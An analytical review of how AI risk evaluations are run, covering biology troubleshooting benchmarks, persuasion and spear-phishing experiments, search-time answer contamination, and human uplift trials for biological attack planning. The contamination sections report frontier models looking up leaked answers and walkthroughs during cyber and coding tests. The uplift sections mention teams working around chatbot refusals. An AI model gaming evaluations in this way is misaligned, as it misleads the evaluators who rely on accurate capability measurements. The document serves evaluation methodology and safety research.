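
With these numbers, OpenAI's model leads by 11 points in the unequal comparison, trails by 1 point when neither model has a browser, and leads by 5 points when both do. The 5-point lead is the figure that matters. The calculation assumes that a browser helps the competitor, which may not be true of a model with no practice using one.

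The closest thing to an equal test came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. On four of its biology tests, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This suggests that gpt-oss adds a little to what DeepSeek R1 could already do. But DeepSeek R1 hadn't had the extra training that those versions had, and OpenAI notes that the software connecting it to the browser introduced some uncertainty. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

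On TroubleshootingBench, a test of laboratory problem-solving, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, both before and after the extra training. This is the result that fits OpenAI's claim least well. The test's protocols are not available online, so browsing is less likely to explain the lead, although background reading could still have helped. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what downloadable models can do. They also warn that many releases that each add a little could eventually reach a dangerous level.

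### When the protocol is already in the question

A model can have the right protocol and still be unable to help when an experiment fails. Written protocols leave out much of the *tacit knowledge* that experienced scientists gain through practice, such as how hard to shake a tube or what a healthy culture looks like. Someone who follows a protocol without this knowledge may get no result and not know which step went wrong.

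ProtocolQA, a set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can fix a faulty laboratory procedure. Each question contains a commonly published protocol with a serious error in it and describes what happened when somebody followed it. The original questions are multiple-choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer, which is harder and closer to what a scientist would have to do.

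ProtocolQA is partly an open-book test even when the model has no browser, because each question includes the protocol. A model therefore can't fail because it couldn't find one. It isn't given the corrected version, which would be a partial solution. A model with a browser might find the original protocol online and compare the two, so OpenAI blocked sites where that was likely.

TroubleshootingBench makes answers much harder to look up. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They then described realistic mistakes and the failures these would cause. The set has 52 protocols with three questions each. OpenAI also used a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of its answers are meant to be known only to people who have tried the procedure, and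 others require knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors.

| Test | What the question contains | Expert scores | OpenAI's result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | A question and possible answers | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | A published protocol with an error, and the failed result | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below 42% |
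| TroubleshootingBench | An unpublished protocol with an error, and the failed result | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below 36.4% |

The models beat most individual experts on the tacit-knowledge test, but fell short of the typical expert on ProtocolQA even though they had the whole protocol. This fits the idea that documents supply facts better than they supply troubleshooting skill. The formats could also explain some of the difference, because a model can eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice test but not when it must write its own answer. All these results are from 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then.

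The expert scores are less exact than they look. OpenAI's model card describes the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA as the consensus score of 19 scientists, but Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile. On TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues compared models with 12 experts on 52 questions, one per protocol. With so few questions, a score of about 36% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 50%, so a model that scores just below the expert threshold may be as good as the experts.

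Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into protocols from the internet, because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at this kind of task. After the training, it still scored below experts on ProtocolQA. An outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from OpenAI's risk thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

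These tests also give the model information that a novice might not have. The model learns from the question that something went wrong and gets an accurate description of the failure in a scientist's words. At the bench, a novice may not notice the failure for days, may describe it badly or may have made several mistakes at once. A model that passes ProtocolQA can diagnose a well-described problem, but only laboratory trials can show whether a novice would describe the problem well enough and then carry out the repair.

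## Information about a person: persuasion and phishing experiments

In persuasion and phishing experiments, the target documentation is a profile of the person the model is trying to persuade or deceive. It may include their age, politics, employer and current projects, or the reasons they give for an opinion. Much of this is often public, and models can infer more from what people write. It is less clear how much a profile helps a model that already argues well.

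### The same data for GPT-4 and for people

The clearest experiment gave human and AI persuaders the same personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for 600 short written debates. Participants first answered survey questions on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms.

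The researchers' platform randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers. After ten minutes of debate, the participant rated the proposition again. The table compares the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate. Each row covers 150 debates.

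| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human without the data | Reference | |
| Human with the data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so +81.2% means the odds were 1.812 times as high. Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 with the data being more persuasive than a human without it 64.4% of the time, excluding ties (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

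A one-sided test would have compared only GPT-4 with the data and humans without it. Its lead of 81.2% could then have come from better arguments, from the data or from both, and a critic could have objected that people would do just as well with the same data. With all four groups, the lead can be split into two parts:

*1.812 ≈ 1.219 × 1.487.*

The first factor is GPT-4's advantage when neither side has the data, and the second is GPT-4's gain from having it. The critic's objection also fails, because humans with the data did no better than humans without it. When both had the data, GPT-4's odds were 1.812 ÷ 0.843 = 2.15 times as high as the humans'. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.3, so it is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 beat equally informed people.

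The data's benefit to GPT-4 is much less certain. The original article reported a statistically significant gain (P = 0.04). The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), published on 3 September, attributes that result to a calculation error and gives a gain of 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). It advises caution in crediting GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

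The correction still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. That claim depends on the ratio of GPT-4's gain from the data to the humans' gain, which is 1.487 ÷ 0.843 = 1.76. A rough interval for this ratio, again calculated from the published intervals, is 1.0 to 3.1, so this claim is also borderline.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) wrongly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, although the comparison was with humans. Because of that figure, its experiment personalises the text in every condition that uses a model, so it can't measure what personalisation adds.

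The humans and GPT-4 also worked under different conditions, although they received the same information. The humans had to read the profile and work out how to use it during a four-minute opening, with no extra time. GPT-4 can read six facts almost instantly, and it was instructed to use them astutely. People might have gained something from the data if they'd had an hour to prepare.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper covering the first 820 participants, reports small shifts in opinion. People who debated a human with no information about them moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's view, while those who debated GPT-4 with such information moved 0.14 points towards it. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side.

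### Less than half a percentage point

A far larger set of experiments found that personal data makes models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and explained their initial view in their own words.

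The researchers tested three ways of using this information. The simplest was to include the person's initial rating and explanation in the model's prompt. The second was to train models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine further items, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third was to give the same personal information to a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of a dozen or more possible replies will persuade the person most.

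Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than 5% of the effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Reward model, with openly available models | 2.32 |
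| Reward model, with models their developers had already trained extensively | 0.63 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting matter more than personalisation. This is clearly true of the prompt to use facts, which an attacker can write in a minute without knowing anything about the target. It is less clear for the reward model. With models that already had extensive training, such as GPT-4.5, the reward model added 0.63 points, only 0.2 more than personal information did, and the interval for personal information includes 0.63.

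### Why the two results differ

They may not differ by much. Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval for what the data added to GPT-4 includes zero, so it is compatible with a very small gain. Their experiment also could not have detected an effect as small as 0.43 points. Individual shifts in the working paper had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The margin of error for a difference between two groups of 150 people is then

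*1.96 × 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.27 points,*

which corresponds to about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is some 16 times the gain in the larger study.

The profile may also have helped more in the debates. Participants there argued a randomly assigned side, so what they wrote often revealed little about their real views, and GPT-4 spoke only three times. In the UK conversations, people discussed the issue with the model for an average of seven turns. A model without a profile could therefore learn much of what it needed from the conversation, much as an agent without a network map can scan the network.

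Response length could matter as well. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so a profile might have made a real difference by helping it choose the best argument. A model that can write several paragraphs can make several arguments instead of choosing one. Each additional factual claim in the UK conversations was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the average gain from personal information was about the same as that associated with one or two extra claims. Nobody has tested these explanations by varying the length of the conversation and the profile together.

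### A profile of the wrong person

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. The 2024 working paper mentions one trial in which demographic and political data did not significantly help GPT-4, one in which tailoring to psychological profiles clearly helped, and one in which it helped slightly. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise describe gains in some studies but little improvement over a good generic message in others. These comparisons depend on the quality of the generic message, because a weak one makes any profile look valuable.

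*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also tested the effect of using the wrong person's profile. Its two studies compared generic donation appeals with appeals personalised for the recipient or for somebody else. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study. Appeals written for the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

A bad profile is therefore worse than none, and an attacker who gathers profiles automatically will get some wrong. If a share *e* of profiles describe the wrong person, a correct profile adds *g* and a wrong one costs *h*, then profiling pays on average when

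*(1 − e) × g > e × h.*

If 4% of profiles are wrong, profiling is worthwhile as long as the loss from a wrong profile is less than 24 times the gain from a correct one.

### Phishing emails written from a profile

That 4% comes from a phishing experiment. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that gathered its own target documentation. For each of the 51 volunteers who were to get an AI-written email, a GPT-4o agent searched the web, read two to five sources, such as a personal website or an employer's page, and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on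 the profile.

The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8%, the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The targets were fairly easy to research because the volunteers mostly came from universities, where people often have public pages, and the agent already knew their affiliation and field from the sign-up form. An attacker with only a common name would make more mistakes, but one targeting a particular company would at least know the employer.

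The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know until afterwards that the study was about phishing. The researchers split the 101 volunteers into four groups of about 25, two of which got AI-written emails.

| Email | What the writer knew | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | That recipients were at a university | 12% |
| Written by human experts | That recipients were students or researchers | 54% |
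| Written by the model | An individual profile | 54% |
| Written by the model, with human corrections | An individual profile | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the model performed on par with human experts, but only the model had a profile of each recipient. The experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research jobs and sent it to their whole group. The model's emails got no more clicks than theirs. Experts with the same profiles might have beaten the model, or the profiles might have added little because an offer of research work already suited nearly everybody in the group. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single email would work as well on a larger and more varied audience.

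The groups are also very small. The 95% interval for 54% of 25 people is roughly 35% to 71%, and the true click rates of the experts and the model could differ by more than 25 points in either direction. The spam differed from the other emails in wording and in what it offered, so the large gap between them doesn't isolate the value of the profile. Sending emails the model wrote with and without profiles would have measured that value. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

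The tool's saving in labour is clearer than any advantage in persuasion. When the researchers did its work by hand for four people, gathering the information took an average of 23 minutes and writing the email another 10. The tool cost about four cents per email, or about $40 for 1,000 targets, compared with some 560 hours of work by hand. Profiling previously made sense only for valuable targets, but an attacker with the model can afford to profile everyone on a staff list.

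*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger study, of 9,000 people at a large university, in which emails written by a language model also worked as well as emails by communications professionals. The emails came from within the recipients' own organisation, which can itself make a message seem credible, so the result is weak evidence about the value of individual profiles.

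### Experts with weeks to prepare

The human persuaders in Salvi and colleagues' study were ordinary participants with no preparation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave human persuaders a much better chance. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues, and all the human persuaders except the random laypeople knew the issues in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many points further the AI models moved them.

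| Human persuaders | Notice | Paid research | Live practice | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | None | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 4 days | None | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days | None | None | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
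| Elite debaters after coaching | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues by vote. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. The bottom row gives the AI's lead within the coaching experiment alone. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

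The paper doesn't describe either side receiving a profile of its audience, so these leads don't come from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute them mostly to speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

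The debaters had plenty of time to collect facts but little time to deliver them. To keep out AI-written messages, the researchers didn't let them paste in prepared text, and the debaters couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers would be faster. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed the humans, so the AI's lead over experts who can use their notes freely could be smaller.

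In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and the model raised them by 21.3 pence. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which again is information about the topic rather than the donor.

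When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

All the persuaders in these conversations were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. A friend or colleague also has years of information about the person, far more than the survey answers and short explanations supplied in the personalisation experiments.

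## When web search finds the answer to the test

Web search makes a test more realistic, since a real attacker has it too, but it may also let the model find the answer key. A higher score may then measure lookup instead of skill in biology or hacking. Biology and cyber tests often have published answers, because researchers put their questions online for others to reuse and players in hacking competitions post walkthroughs afterwards. Persuasion tests differ, because no web page gives the argument that will change a particular stranger's mind.

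*Solution contamination* occurs when a model under test has access to material that reveals the answer. Unlike memorization, it can affect questions published after the model's training ended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, counts material as contamination only if it goes beyond what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. A walkthrough of a competition puzzle counts, because nobody publishes one for breaking into a particular company. But a published exploit for a known flaw may not count if the test imitates an attack on unpatched servers, since a real attacker could download the same exploit.

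### CAISI's audit of its own logs

In November 2025, CAISI published an audit of logs from tests it had run for other purposes. There were too many logs for people to read, so three language models reviewed each one, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model had the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which the cheating had succeeded.

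One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent proves success by submitting a hidden string of text. In another, SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real past faults in open-source software, so later versions of the software contain the answer. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by using leaked solutions in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. The reviewers may have missed other cases.

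CAISI found only two models that looked up answers on the web. On Cybench, GPT-5 used online answers or walkthroughs in three cases and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up the repaired code in two of its 498 tasks. The published percentages average these models with others that never did this, so they understate o3's own rate on SWE-bench Verified, which was 0.4%, though even that would hardly change a score. Cybench has so few puzzles that each one a model solves only by looking up the answer can add 2.5 percentage points to its score.

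These models date from 2025, and NIST warns that the problem may grow as models become more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every frontier model it examined sometimes took forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests, including searching online for solutions.

The models in CAISI's audit weren't always breaking a rule when they looked up answers, since the instructions for Cybench hadn't told them not to. CAISI counts any route that defeats the purpose of a test as cheating, whatever the model understood. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends that testers state their rules clearly, close loopholes and review their logs. It also asks benchmark developers to specify what internet access an agent should have. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other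 evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their logs.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, agents may still install software and visit approved sites, because CAISI had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. CAISI also changed the rules for CVE-Bench, which had confined agents to the files they were given. Agents may now download and study the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up exploit code or analyses of the flaw. The new rule is more realistic, though an attacker could also use published exploits.

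Going offline doesn't remove every leak. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file by accident, and agents found it there.

### Answers on Hugging Face

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, looked for leaked answers in general question sets. Its paper *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions, SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one it had found and chose the one it had found.

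Han and colleagues' headline figure is that this happened on about 3% of questions. The rate was about 3.4% on HLE, 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, and about 1% on SimpleQA. It was 2.1% across all nine runs combined.

The researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again to check whether they were simply easier than the others. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score, but it plots the result as a difference in accuracy, which suggests percentage points. The abstract of a later version of *Search-Time Data Contamination*, on the NeurIPS website, mentions the fall but gives no figure.

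If accuracy on the contaminated HLE questions fell by 15 points, the effect on the whole score was

*3.4% × 15 = 0.5 points.*

Half a point can matter when two models have close scores, but it is a small error for most purposes. CAISI cites the 15% in its summary of earlier research without mentioning that it applies only to the contaminated questions, which makes the effect look about thirty times as large as it is.

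The true share of contaminated questions could be higher or lower than the reported rates. Han and colleagues' checker looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained certain letters, so it missed answers in blogs, papers and elsewhere. It could also produce false positives, because it searched for "hle" to detect Humanity's Last Exam, and those letters also occur in words such as "athlete". The rates apply only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

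### How much of the gain is lookup?

Search raised scores by far more than half a point. With search, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and blocking Hugging Face reduced the gain only slightly. The rest could have come from legitimate research or from answers that had leaked elsewhere.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a language model check whether the text an agent retrieved contained the answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, including 149 from HLE. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

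| Question set | Without search | With search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE, medical | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Copying can't have added more to a score than the share of questions with leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, search added 12.2 points, of which copying accounts for at most 0.9. MedMCQA is an older set of exam questions that many websites reproduce, and there copying could have mattered much more. If the leaked questions were as easy as the rest, the agent would have got 72.5% of them right without search, and copying would account for at most

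*24.3% × 27.5 = 6.7 points*

of the 14.9 that search added. These limits assume that the detector found every leak. On one set that people checked by hand, it missed about one in six.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the HLE questions that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure matches the difference between the agent's overall HLE score, 24.8%, and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. But only three of the 149 questions had leaked answers, so copying can't explain a four-point difference. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives a negative number, even though that set had by far the most leaks.

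The leak rate also varies greatly between agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while the rate for Tongyi DeepResearch was 2.7%. Testers therefore can't apply a correction measured on one agent to another.

### When a blocklist removes real information

Testers often block websites that contain answers. ProtocolQA tests whether models can repair faulty laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI blocked protocols.io, a site where scientists share their methods, to keep agents from looking up the original protocols during this test.

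But a real attacker can read protocols.io, and comparing a faulty protocol with a good one is a sensible first step in a real laboratory. Blocking the site therefore leads the test to understate what someone with a bad copy of a protocol could achieve, while allowing it leads the test to overstate how well the model would handle mistakes that aren't in the written text, such as a sample left out of the freezer.

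Which sources are blocked can also change how a model compares with experts. In an earlier system card, OpenAI's o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a lower score for o3 after further efforts to remove contamination, and every model in its comparison falls below the median expert. The original lead was about one question out of 108, so neither result shows a clear difference between o3 and the median expert.

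For hacking puzzles, OpenAI had o3 search for every web domain with a walkthrough or the source code of a puzzle, and then blocked those domains. It also blocked pages that contained a puzzle's answer or, in most cases, its name. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser afterwards. But if one walkthrough is on a large code-sharing site, blocking the whole domain also removes the agent's access to the manuals and tools there. This could be one reason browsing so rarely helped in those tests.

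OpenAI focused on results without browsing when it tested ChatGPT agent on hacking puzzles. The product can always browse, so these scores are for a set-up that its users don't have. They may be a fair measure of the model's own hacking skill, but signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are meant to test models with the tool access they expect users to have.

### What each remedy gives up

Testers can let the model search freely when tasks are unpublished, because the answers aren't online. Browsing somewhat improved results on OpenAI's unpublished test of tacit knowledge, for example, and a leaked answer key is an unlikely explanation. But outsiders can't check secret questions, and good ones take a long time to produce. Experts submitted more than 100 protocols for TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI kept 52. A test that uses only unpublished problems also leaves out cases in which an attacker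 would find the solution online, so it can understate the value of search.

Testers can instead write questions about facts too recent for the model to have memorized. LiveBrowseComp, a test of web research, uses only facts from the last 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models with tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on the older BrowseComp, although people solved a similar number of tasks on both. But the questions soon go out of date, and scores from different editions are hard to compare. Recent facts are also poorly suited to testing a model on laboratory methods that have been in print for decades.

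A frozen copy of the web would let testers remove known answers once and give every model the same pages. Han and colleagues tried something similar by restricting Perplexity's search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but stayed well above those without search. Some of the fall may come from removing leaks and some from losing useful new pages. The filter may also have let through pages with no recorded date. In a cyber test, a frozen copy would lack recent vulnerability notices, which an attacker could need. An early cut-off date also wouldn't remove exam questions that were online before someone collected them into a benchmark.

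Testers can keep most of the live web available by combining blocklists with log review. Blocklists alone miss copies, because people re-upload restricted datasets. Han and colleagues found copies with the canary string removed, a marker that helps developers keep test questions out of training data. Reviewers can catch some of what gets through, but only if they have complete logs, and they must then decide how to score the affected tasks. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, five of them by finding the answer. Counting those five as failures gives a score of 25%, while leaving them out gives 25 of 95, or 26.3%. Either score could be too low, because the model might have solved all five unaided. Testers can find out by running those tasks again with the source blocked, as Han and colleagues did.

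Reporting scores with and without search requires a second run, but it shows readers how much of the score depends on the web. The comparison doesn't separate research from looking up the test's answers, and the balance between the two can differ widely, as it did between MedXpertQA and MedMCQA. If testers also published the number of tasks on which the agent retrieved the answer, readers could work out how much of the gain copying could explain.

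## What information human control groups receive

People can look things up too, so the results of a test that involves people depend on what both they and the model are allowed to read. This applies to uplift trials, in which the model helps one group of people, and to human baselines, in which the model works alone.

Unequal access to information can distort these comparisons in either direction, and the distortion isn't visible in the final scores. If the control group in an uplift trial has no search engine, the model gets credit for facts that anyone could have looked up. If the experts in a baseline can search and the model can't, the model looks weaker than it would be in real use.

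### Two early trials of attack planning

The first two large trials, both published in early 2024, gave every participant internet access. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had teams of three researchers play groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot from summer 2023, a different one for each team. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. None could use printed material, the dark web or non-English sources.

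Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, a difference consistent with chance (P = 0.64). But only four teams worked without a chatbot. A 95% interval for the chatbot's effect, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the trial could easily have missed a half-point improvement.

The chatbot teams also got less help from their models than the study design suggests. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, which meant they worked much like the control group.

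A further team, with members skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research during the exercise, not to the model. The 5.24 is not fully comparable with the other teams' scores, because only four experts marked this plan and it did not go through a joint review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The other teams could have found the same papers, but equal access to the literature didn't mean that the teams read it equally well, and such differences could have hidden a small effect of the chatbots.

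OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 "students", OpenAI's term for people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use the internet and whatever they already knew, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours.

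Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI notes that a test of total accuracy alone, without that correction, would have given a significant result.

The biologists' larger gain could come from their expertise or from the version of the model they used. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

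Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web. This matters less here than in a test of a model working alone, because a person with a browser and a chatbot can find a paper and copy the relevant passage into the chat. But doing so takes time and the skill to recognise the right passage, and a model with its own browser might have found a better one.

Internet access also helped the control group more than OpenAI had expected. Participants had little trouble finding detailed published material, which left less for the model to add. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either trial as conclusive, given their extensive limitations.

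### When the model may have replaced the internet

Later in 2024, OpenAI ran a similar trial with a newer model, GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. The card lists these as alternatives and doesn't specify whether the people with a model could also use the internet, as they could in the earlier trial. It also doesn't give the number of participants.

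The answer changes what the trial measured. Let *I* be the average score with the internet alone, *M* with the model alone and *B* with both. Nearly every attacker with a model also has the internet, so the uplift that matters is

*B − I.*

If the people with a model had no internet, the trial measured *M − I* instead. In an invented example, people score 40% with the internet, 45% with the model and 55% with both. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but a trial without internet in the model group would measure only 5, making the model look safer than it is. If the internet alone helped more than the model alone, a real uplift could even appear as a loss.

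Anthropic's trials avoid this ambiguity. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, the control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups in the trial for the Claude 4 models had 8 to 10 people each. Anthropic recruited participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps.

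People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, got much higher scores and made far fewer critical mistakes than the control group, in Anthropic's words as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that excerpts its post. A difference has to be large to stand out in groups this small. With nine people in each group, the 95% margin of error is

*2.12 × s × √(2 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.0 × s,*

where *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much people in the same group differ. The trial could therefore only reliably detect an effect bigger than the typical difference between one participant and another.

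"Basic internet resources" is a vague description of what a control group receives, since it could mean the whole public web or something narrower. An attacker at a university can read paywalled journals, and a control group without that access would make the model look more useful to that attacker than it is.

In Anthropic's later virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with an agentic version of Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's safety report. An agentic model can use tools itself, so some of the assisted group's gain may come from better searching. Users of the agentic version would also get this benefit, but someone with only the model's chat window might not.

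### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these trials ended with a written answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models help people do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The trial used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus.

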